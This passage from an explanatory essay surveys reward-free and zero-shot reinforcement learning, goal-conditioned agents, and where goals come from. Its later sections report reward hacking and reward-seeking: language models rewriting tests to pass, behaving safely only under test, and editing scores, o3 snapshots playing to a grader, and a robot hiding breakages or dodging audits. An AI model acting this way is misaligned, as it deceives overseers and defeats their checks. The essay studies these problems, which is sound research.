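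For the robot with 100 positions, preparing for every reward therefore takes about 100 times as much experience as learning one task. In the worst case, it is worthwhile only if the owner eventually sets at least about 100 tasks. If we add the battery and the parcel checklist, the robot has 160,000 combined states and the factor is 160,000. Large penalties also increase the experience needed. If a broken vase counts as much as 1,000 deliveries, scaling the rewards to the range from 0 to 1 makes a delivery worth about 0.001. To plan deliveries as precisely as before, the robot needs an ε 1,000 times smaller, and so a million times as many episodes.

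These bounds assume that states are unrelated to one another. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to environments where a set of features describes the transitions. Its agent also explores by maximising a reward it generates itself. Most of the larger experiments use neural networks instead and lack such guarantees.

### Turning a reward into a policy without more training

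In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent must act well as soon as it receives a new reward, without further training or planning. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced the best-known method, forward-backward representations, in 2021. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside competing methods.

Let m(s, a, s⁺) be the expected discounted number of visits to a state s⁺ after taking action a in state s, divided by how common s⁺ is in the training data. The value of the action under any reward r is then the average of m × r over the data. The method learns two neural networks, F and B, that each output a list of numbers, and a family of policies with one policy for every list z:

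m(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. F summarises where the agent will go and B summarises the places it might reach. During training, the agent draws z at random and adjusts both networks until the predicted visits obey a version of the Bellman equation. In this version, the visits to s⁺ from the current state equal 1 if the agent is in s⁺ now and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the visits to s⁺ from the next state.

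When a reward arrives, the agent computes

z = average of B(s) × r(s) over the data

and follows π_z. This works because F · z is then the average of F · B × r, which is the value of the action. To send the robot to a particular place g, the owner can set z = B(g), which corresponds to a reward for being at g and nowhere else.

For the parcel robot, F could contain just two numbers for each route, its discounted deliveries and its discounted breakages, and the reward would then become z = (1, −c). The calculation is the same as with successor features, but nobody has to choose the features. However, the entries of a learned F don't usually represent anything as recognisable as a broken vase, so the owner can't read the risks from them.

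Di Ventura and colleagues classify methods like this one as direct or compositional. A direct method learns values or policies for each task as a whole, while a compositional one learns parts, such as expected visits, and combines them with the reward later. They also call a method "pseudo reward-free" if its training uses made-up rewards.

| Method | Type | Made-up rewards in training? | What happens when the task arrives |
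|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning | direct | yes, one for each goal | the policy takes the goal as an input |
| Functional reward encoding | direct | yes | a network turns examples of rewarded states into a code for the policy |
| Successor features with a fixed set of policies | compositional | no | the agent fits the weights and compares the stored policies |
| Forward-backward representations | compositional | yes, one for each z | the agent computes z |
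| Proto successor measures | compositional | no | the agent searches for the best policy |

Methods that train without rewards have to do more computation afterwards. Di Ventura and colleagues concede that there is no agreed limit on how much an agent may search before it stops counting as zero-shot. Ringstrom and Schrater's planner would not meet their definition of zero-shot, because it works out a new plan for each task.

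### Where the errors come from

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the possible loss of value into three types of error. Inference error arises when the agent can't combine its components exactly, for instance because none of its stored policies suits the task. Reward error arises when its encoding of the reward leaves something out. Approximation error comes from limited data and networks.

Forward-backward representations have no separate reward error, but they assume that lists of a fixed length can describe all the visits. If the lists are too short, the kitchen and the study may get the same B, and then no reward can send the robot to one and not the other. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when suitable lists exist. It also proposes a simpler variant, which learned its intended representation with errors 100,000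 times smaller and performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains.

Even when the networks are good enough, the agent can fail because of its data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of z depends mostly on places that are common in the data, even if the task depends on a rare one. Suppose one recorded position in 1,000 shows a broken vase, and the owner labels 1,000 positions at random with rewards. There is a 37% chance that none of the labelled positions shows a broken vase, in which case z contains no penalty and the robot takes the short route. The paper's remedy is to account for where the candidate policy would go. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) addresses the problem earlier, by training several copies of F and collecting data that should reduce the uncertainty they reveal. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*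 (2025) points out that an agent that learns only from recorded data can also misjudge actions that the data don't contain.

These problems grow with the size of the environment. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), zero-shot methods work well in simple environments but struggle with complex, unstable bodies, because unguided exploration rarely produces useful experience. *BFM-Zero* (2025) avoided this by using motion-capture recordings to steer training towards human movement. The trained model controls a real Unitree G1 humanoid and can pursue a reward, reach a pose or track a motion without retraining. This is good evidence that one trained model can serve many tasks outside a gridworld. But the recordings guided which movements the agent learned, so it didn't discover its skills from interaction alone.

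### Learning from goal states

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs neither a reward function nor recordings of people. One network turns a state and an action into a point, and another turns a goal into a point in the same space. Training moves the two points closer together if the agent later reached the goal in the same run, and farther apart if the goal comes from a different run.

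Suppose the parcel robot turned left in the hall and was in the kitchen some time later. The networks have to pick out the kitchen from four candidates, the other three being places from other runs. If the kitchen is at distance 1 and the others are at distance 3, they give the kitchen a probability of

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 3e⁻³) = 0.71

and training adjusts the distances to raise this figure. The policy then learns to choose actions whose points lie close to the goal it has been given.

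Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, tested how far this method improves with deeper networks. Reinforcement learning usually uses two to five layers, and they went up to 1,024. On ten simulated tasks, they counted how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Six of the tasks were:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
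| Four-legged "ant" in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant in a maze where it must first move away from the goal | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement in the last row is about 1,000-fold, but the humanoid still spends only 6% of its time near the goal.

The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, soft actor-critic learned faster at first, but the contrastive agent eventually caught up. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm that here received a reward of 1 near the goal. The other methods compared included some that imitate earlier runs. The reward-based algorithms did not improve with more than four layers, which suggests that a goal-reaching objective can benefit more from large networks than a sparse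 reward does, at least with these algorithms. The deep contrastive agents also took longer to train. On the task with a humanoid on open ground, training took 11 hours with 64 layers, against half an hour for soft actor-critic.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether depth helps the agent to explore or to learn from what it finds. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep. Both did badly when the collector was shallow, so a deep network can't make up for poor exploration.

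Later work achieved some of the same gains with a much shallower network. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a goal can be short while the route around the walls is long, and ordinary networks start out biased towards straight lines. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, instead measured distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space that represents branching routes more naturally. With 64 layers, their humanoid spent 240 steps at the goal in the U-shaped maze, compared with about 100 for Wang and colleagues' 1,024-layer agent and 159 in the table above. It also trained more than 12 times faster than the 1,024-layer agent. On open ground, where routes are straight, the hyperbolic version performed worse unless the researchers made the space almost flat.

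The two groups disagree about what counts as success in this maze. Wang and colleagues present their humanoid's vault over the wall as a new ability. Klein and colleagues saw a shallower agent make a similar vault and fall over on landing, and they consider this undesirable because the agent hasn't learned to walk to the goal and stay there. The goal specified only a position, not how the agent should get there.

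### Joining short experiences

An agent that receives its task late may need to combine experience from separate runs, which researchers call stitching. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated ant on journeys of at most three units and tested it on journeys of up to six. With a four-layer network, the ant reached only the nearest test goal, but with 64 layers it sometimes reached the farthest.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied the problem in a grid where an agent carries boxes. The agent trained on moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter, and was then tested on moving them to the opposite quarter, which takes two such moves. An agent that learned values step by step from a reward did this almost perfectly with one box but failed every time with four. Even with one box,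 the contrastive agent did much worse when its training included no complete example. Agents failed partly because they sometimes carried one box to the final quarter too early, which created arrangements they had never seen.

The contrastive agent did better when every arrangement in the test was familiar. After training on tasks where it had to move three boxes out of four, it could often move all four. In such tests, larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both types of agent, and network size mattered more than the type of agent.

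Explicit subgoals also help. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods on recorded data that contain only short fragments of the required journeys. In a medium-sized ant maze, contrastive learning scored 53, the paper's own method scored 78, and HIQL, which breaks a journey into subgoals, scored 93. HIQL scored highest in all five environments of this kind. This supports Ringstrom and Schrater's emphasis on building long plans out of shorter ones, although HIQL learns its subgoals from data and has no option kernel.

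Deeper networks help less reliably when the agent can't collect new data. In Wang and colleagues' tests on recorded data, going from 4 to 64 layers helped slightly on one dataset and hurt badly on two. Klein and colleagues' curved space improved average success on all eight recorded datasets they tried, but neither their agent nor the ordinary one could reliably cross the largest mazes.

### Predicting the time to a goal

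Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, come closer to the kind of planning that Ringstrom and Schrater want. Their method, Isomorphic Embedding Learning, predicts how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This expected time, V(x, g), is 0 at the goal g and elsewhere satisfies

V(x, g) = 1 + E[V(x′, g)],

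where x′ is the next state. Times can be added along a route, and they can differ by direction. The parcel robot can enter the cellar in one step, for example, but needs much longer to get out if the door locks behind it. Klein and colleagues' distances are the same both ways, so they can't represent such a door.

Boock and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable map φ of the states gives the expected time exactly, as

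V(x, g) = (φ(g) − φ(x)) · ω(g),

where ω(g) is a direction associated with the goal. The method learns φ from recorded runs by comparing pairs of states with the number of steps between them. It then selects up to 8,192 recorded states, links them into a graph, and finds the shortest path to the goal. The agent heads for the next state on that path.

On a recorded dataset from the largest ant maze tested, antmaze-ultra-play, the method scored 73.8. HILP, an earlier method that also learns distances in time, scored 56.0, and two reward-based methods adapted to goals scored 41.8 and 16.5. Most of the gain came from planning. When Boock and colleagues gave their agent HILP's simpler planner, which repeatedly aims for a midpoint, it scored 55.8, no better than HILP. Planning with a graph that had the same distance in both directions raised the score to 65.2, and directed distances raised it to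 73.8. Directed distances clearly helped on four of the six datasets and slightly hurt on two. Boock and colleagues left contrastive learning out of the comparison because it trains on actual goals, which they considered unfair.

The graph also captures direction less well than the theory. For stability, it uses the ordinary distance between two points multiplied by

e^(β(1 − cos ξ)),

where ξ is the angle between the step and the goal's direction. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, going one way along a link can cost at most 22% more than going the other way. The graph can therefore represent a slope but not a door that locks.

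The model's errors have a larger effect on long journeys. Boock and colleagues bound the error in V by the error in predicting one step, multiplied by a factor that includes 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is close to 1 when the goal is hard to reach. At ρ = 0.99, 1/(1 − ρ) is 100. Expected time is also a poor guide when an agent might fail permanently. On the short parcel route, one run in ten never ends in a delivery, so the expected delivery time is infinite, as it would be with any nonzero chance of breakage. Feasibility planning avoids this problem by comparing the chance of success first and the time second.

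### Naming the task

These experiments show that agents can learn skills in large environments before anybody writes a reward for the final task. They are weaker evidence against reward itself, because forward-backward representations prepare the agent for a family of rewards, and the agent then usually receives one. Even contrastive learning, which needs only a goal state, can be described as reward maximisation. Wang and colleagues define its objective as maximising a reward equal to the probability of being at the goal on the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ.

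A goal state is easier to supply than a reward function, but it leaves more out. If the parcel robot's only goal is "parcel at the door" and γ is 0.9, it takes the short route, just as it would with a breakage penalty of zero. The designer also decides which parts of a state can be goals. In the mazes, goals are positions, so a user can't ask an agent trained in one to arrive standing up.

Some goals can't be expressed as a fixed reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a single state that should choose its actions evenly. The standard method prepares policies that are each best for some reward, and it can miss the policy that chooses evenly. The paper's version trains policies that act more randomly, so that the agent can also pursue such goals.

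Most of these agents also learn in conditions a household robot wouldn't have, such as short episodes with a fresh start after each one. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, want agents to acquire skills before a reward makes those skills useful and to apply them later in the same uninterrupted life. They list this among ten desirable properties and know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent.

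None of the large-scale methods produces an option kernel either. Like the successor representation, forward-backward representations store discounted visits, which mix the probability of reaching a state with the time taken to reach it. A robot with a limited battery would therefore need to learn more before it could plan a second delivery.

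## Where goals come from and whether they can be specified safely

A robot that has learned its way around a building still needs a goal. Ringstrom and Schrater replace the reward with a goal and some constraints, but we still have to explain why the agent has that goal. The parcel robot has its goal because its owner wants parcels to arrive. But animals and people have no designer who gave them their goals, and some researchers want machines that choose their own.

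### Bodily needs and evolution

Theories of animal learning can easily become circular, with animals seeking reward and reward defined as whatever animals seek. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield described a "reward paradox": reinforcement learning explains how an animal could optimise its behaviour for a reward function, but not who designed the function. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)*, an account of a talk, quotes their objection to treating value as a single quantity. An animal has to stay fed, watered and warm and keep its standing with others at the same time.

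Bodily needs are therefore one possible source of goals. A thirsty animal values water because its body has a set point for water, as in the homeostatic drives described earlier. Biologists attribute set points to evolution, but evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) therefore look for the origin of goals in chemistry.

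Hamidi and Deacon describe a minimal system with two processes. In one, a group of catalysts produce each other. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would soon stop. When they are combined, the container keeps the catalysts close together and the catalysts make more material for the container, so the system can repair itself after damage. The system can succeed or fail at persisting, and they think this gives it a standard that no designer supplied. They concede that they haven't shown how anything similar would work in a brain, and the theory is a long way from explaining why one person takes up the violin and another chess.

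Hamidi and Deacon also use evolution to argue against the reward hypothesis. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers and doesn't rank one above the other, so they say the completeness axiom fails.

This argument works only if evolution has preferences, because Bowling and colleagues' axioms are about preferences. If evolution has none, there are none for a reward to represent. Hamidi and Deacon's other argument is stronger. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit can violate the independence axiom, just as the parcel robot's limit on breakages did.

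Engineers can imitate evolution with algorithms that keep any variant that meets a minimum standard, instead of searching for the best one. According to Sensorimotor AI, Abel asked in the discussion of Hamidi's talk where the minimum standard comes from. Hamidi again answered that it comes from evolution, but argued that evolution's specific mechanisms, such as species escaping competition by finding new niches, make this a real explanation. A designer who breeds robots would still have to decide which ones to keep.

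### Goals that people learn or invent

People also want things that their bodies don't need, such as a proof of a famous conjecture. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares two explanations of such desires. If reward is an innate signal for things like food, sex and injury, then science and love are only means to those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of goals a person has acquired, we need to explain how the person acquired them. Learning a new goal seems to require a target, but the goal was supposed to provide that target.

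De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about an underlying quantity called "basic value", much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. This would explain how desires can change without a new reward. Someone who wants a doughnut, for example, may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without taking a bite. The evidence can also mislead. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the reward signal responds to sugar, ordinary reinforcement learning settles on the wrong values. The theory doesn't explain what determines basic value, which de Font-Reaulx defines only by its role in motivation.

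An agent might also make new goals out of old ones. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose storing an agent's knowledge as short programs, and cite Davidson and colleagues for the idea that a program can express a goal. The agent could join fragments of two programs, merge similar programs into a more general one, or change a detail, such as the instrument in a program for playing the violin. It would keep a library of programs that it can reshape in many predictable ways, which is a form of empowerment over its own knowledge. Such programs would have the reusable parts that Ringstrom and Schrater want in a goal. But the agent considers adding a program to its library only if the program has helped with a task, and in the paper's example the task is to match a melody for a reward.

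*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that an agent's goals and its view of the world develop together. It defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and it groups distributions that rank equally into one state. In the paper's example, six routes lead to a park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all six the same, while someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

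Amir and colleagues address a circularity in choosing goals. If an agent's values depend on its goal, it can't use them to choose the goal, and a preference among goals would need a further preference to justify it. They suggest choosing goals whose states the agent can reach through a series of limited changes to its policy. They measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a robot turns left half the time and no change may exceed 0.12. Switching directly to turning left 90% of the time would be a change of 0.37, which is too large. If the robot aims for 72% first, it can reach 90% in two changes of about 0.10 each. Similarly, a chess player in the opening does better to aim for control of the centre than for checkmate.

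This shows how an agent might break a goal into manageable ones, but the algorithm starts with a goal the agent already has. Manageable goals also aren't necessarily good, since an agent could probably break every vase in the house quite easily.

### The debaters' estimates

In January 2026, at the final session of its debate series, Sensorimotor AI asked the debaters how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains and how far it can go in building agents.

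| Contender | Biological behaviour | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Lowet | 10–20% | from 50% to 90% after pre-training, where a machine can check the answers |
| Eli Sennesh | 10% | 80%, on a broad definition |
| Fritz Sommer | 10% | "higher than 10%" |
| Tom Ringstrom | 20–30% | about 80% for robotics, about 10% for general intelligence |
| Anne Collins | 10–20% | about 30% |
| Niels Leadholm | 20% | no figure, but sceptical |

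These figures are personal estimates, and it isn't clear what would count as a tenth of behaviour. Lowet pointed out that the basal ganglia, the brain structure most associated with reinforcement learning, take up only 1.5% of the brain's volume, though volume is a poor guide to how much behaviour they influence. The engineering figures differ partly because people counted different things. Sennesh reached 80% only after the moderator persuaded him to include the fine-tuning of language models. Collins said every successful application she had seen depended on engineers adding a lot of structure.

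Ringstrom said reinforcement learning had no chance of explaining how somebody decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Sennesh argued that laboratory experiments hide such decisions, because researchers who train a monkey to look left or right have already chosen its goal and dismiss anything else it does as misbehaviour. Lowet agreed that this was a problem but said nobody had found an experiment for studying how an animal chooses its own goals.

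The group then designed an imaginary Mars rover, with each remaining participant adding one component. They chose empowerment, limited resources, sensors for the rover's internal condition, predictions about timing, and a good simulation for training. Sensorimotor AI concluded that the rover would survive but wouldn't yet know what to do.

### A faulty delivery detector

When a designer does supply the goal, the robot may still achieve it in a way the designer never intended. Suppose the parcel robot registers a delivery whenever a sensor detects that its tray is empty. The robot can then register a delivery by dropping the parcel in the hall, which takes one step and always works.

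| How the owner states the goal | Dropping the parcel | Long route | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with c = 3 and γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | drops it |
| Highest feasibility, then shortest time | 1, at step 1 | 1, at step 4 | drops it |
| F delivered ∧ G ¬broken | 1 | 1 | either |

The formula does slightly better because it ignores speed, but with a three-step deadline it would also favour dropping the parcel. Giving up reward doesn't solve the problem, because all three methods depend on the same sensor. A quantilizer would be safer, because the rate at which couriers dump parcels limits the rate at which it can.

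Programmers meet the same problem when they ask a model for code that passes a set of tests. The goal is yes-or-no, but the model can achieve it by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied such shortcuts in four controlled environments. Language models learned to look safe only when a situation resembled a test, to exaggerate how sure they were of their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score they could edit. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut spread, so a developer who tracked only performance would have noticed nothing wrong.

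The owner could forbid the robot to leave parcels in the hall, but it might then leave them in the kitchen. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that repairs like this can keep up with a capable agent. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers an agent whose reward depends on a user's step count. The agent could raise the count by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If its reward also depends on the user showing no distress, it could find a way to suppress the signs of distress.

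### What an overseer can check

An option kernel would help the owner find the fault in the tray sensor, because it would predict a successful delivery at step 1 in the hall, where there is no customer. The robot's value of 0.9 is also suspicious, because a real delivery takes at least two steps and can't be worth more than 0.81, but the owner couldn't tell from that number what went wrong. As before, a reward maximiser with a model of the house could produce the same record, so the owner benefits from having the record rather than from giving up reward.

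Explicit constraints are also easier to test than a single learned score. The owner can knock over a vase in front of the camera and see whether the "broken" detector responds.

But predictions and detectors can contain the same mistake. If the robot's map labels the hall as the customer's door, the kernel will predict with certainty that the parcel will be delivered to the door. The owner therefore needs independent evidence, such as phone calls to customers. If the robot dumps 5% of its parcels, calls about 50 randomly chosen deliveries have a 92% chance of revealing at least one dumped parcel. But if the robot can work out which customers will get a call, it can dump only other customers' parcels, and the calls will reveal nothing.

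### Does training on reward produce reward-seeking?

Whether a trained system would behave like that depends on what it learned to pursue in training. Turner argued that training on reward need not make an agent want reward, but Højmark and colleagues found that snapshots of o3 increasingly acted on what they believed the grader rewarded. Their most striking example is the broken promise described earlier, though much of their evidence concerns choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Neither style is better, so a model has little reason to switch except that somebody prefers the other.

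In each comparison, the invented documents also described another authority with the opposite preference to the grader's, so that no response could satisfy both. The researchers needed this conflict because an earlier version of the test had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents in which EU law favoured a certain style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law.

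Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 snapshots sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, the results changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

Højmark and colleagues measured these effects in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate that is already near 0 or 1 can't move much further. On this scale, the late snapshot's two promise-breaking rates differ by about 4.2, and the early snapshot's by about 0.75. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion hardly changed how often the late snapshot broke its promise, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise most of the time.

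To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The main limitation is that the o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The trend also varied between evaluations.

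*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that habitually skips difficult tests is hacking its reward, even if it never thinks about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to remove because punishing a bad action may only teach the model more about what the grader checks.

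Theoretical work suggests when reward-seeking is likely to appear. If developers divide training equally among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them earns reward in 1% of training, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward throughout. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a large enough variety of environments lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. But *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises that the outcome can also depend on which strategies a model tries first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

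Training on formulas or goals wouldn't obviously avoid the problem. Something still has to check whether each run achieved the goal, and a model could learn to pursue passing the check.

### Designing better reward functions

Byrnes wants researchers to keep reward and get much better at designing it. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that future general AI may well be a reinforcement learning agent, because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence and Byrnes considers it such an agent. The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent does. For example, reversing the rewards for winning and losing a board game makes the same algorithm an expert at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

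Penalties for dishonesty show why the problem is hard. A designer may want to penalise lying, but the penalty applies only when a lie is detected, so the agent is penalised for being caught. The parcel robot's breakage penalty has the same weakness. With c = 3, the short route is worth 0.486, so the robot takes the long one. If it can hide the pieces so that the owner finds only one broken vase in ten, the average penalty per broken vase falls to 0.3. The short route is then worth 0.81 × (0.9 − 0.03), or about 0.70, and the robot takes it.

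*Reward Function Design*, a companion essay by Byrnes, calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Byrnes thinks such rewards will eventually produce agents that cooperate only when they could be caught. People seem to have other kinds of reward, since they can feel proud of an act nobody saw or distressed at the thought of a faraway friend's suffering. Byrnes suggests that the brain partly bases its rewards on its own thoughts, and that a similar mechanism might make an AI system care about people. The AI system would need a detector for the relevant thoughts, which could make mistakes.

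Byrnes also criticises Silver and Sutton's plan to let user feedback adjust a network that combines many measurements into a reward. If every available combination rewards something dangerous, a better way of choosing among them won't help. Designers currently fix bad rewards by watching what goes wrong and trying again, but Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents useful.

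These predictions are about future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement. Byrnes excludes the language models of 2025 because he thinks their behaviour came mostly from imitating human text. He doesn't propose a reward function, but he thinks a suitable one probably exists, because the brain's rewards sometimes produce kind and capable people. He also accepts that there may be no workable solution.

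Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting and trial-and-error design among the reasons a reward can differ from what its designer wants. The parcel robot, for example, became more willing to risk the vase when the discount factor γ was lower.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer wants. Suppose the owner wrote the parcel robot's reward in a house without vases and never mentioned breakage. A robot that took the written reward literally would set c to 0 and choose the short route in a house with a vase. A robot that considered penalties of 0 and 3 equally likely would value the short route at 0.61 on average and choose the long one, worth 0.66. The robot can be cautious about the vase only because its list of possible rewards includes a penalty for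 breaking it, so the designer still has to anticipate that breakage might matter.
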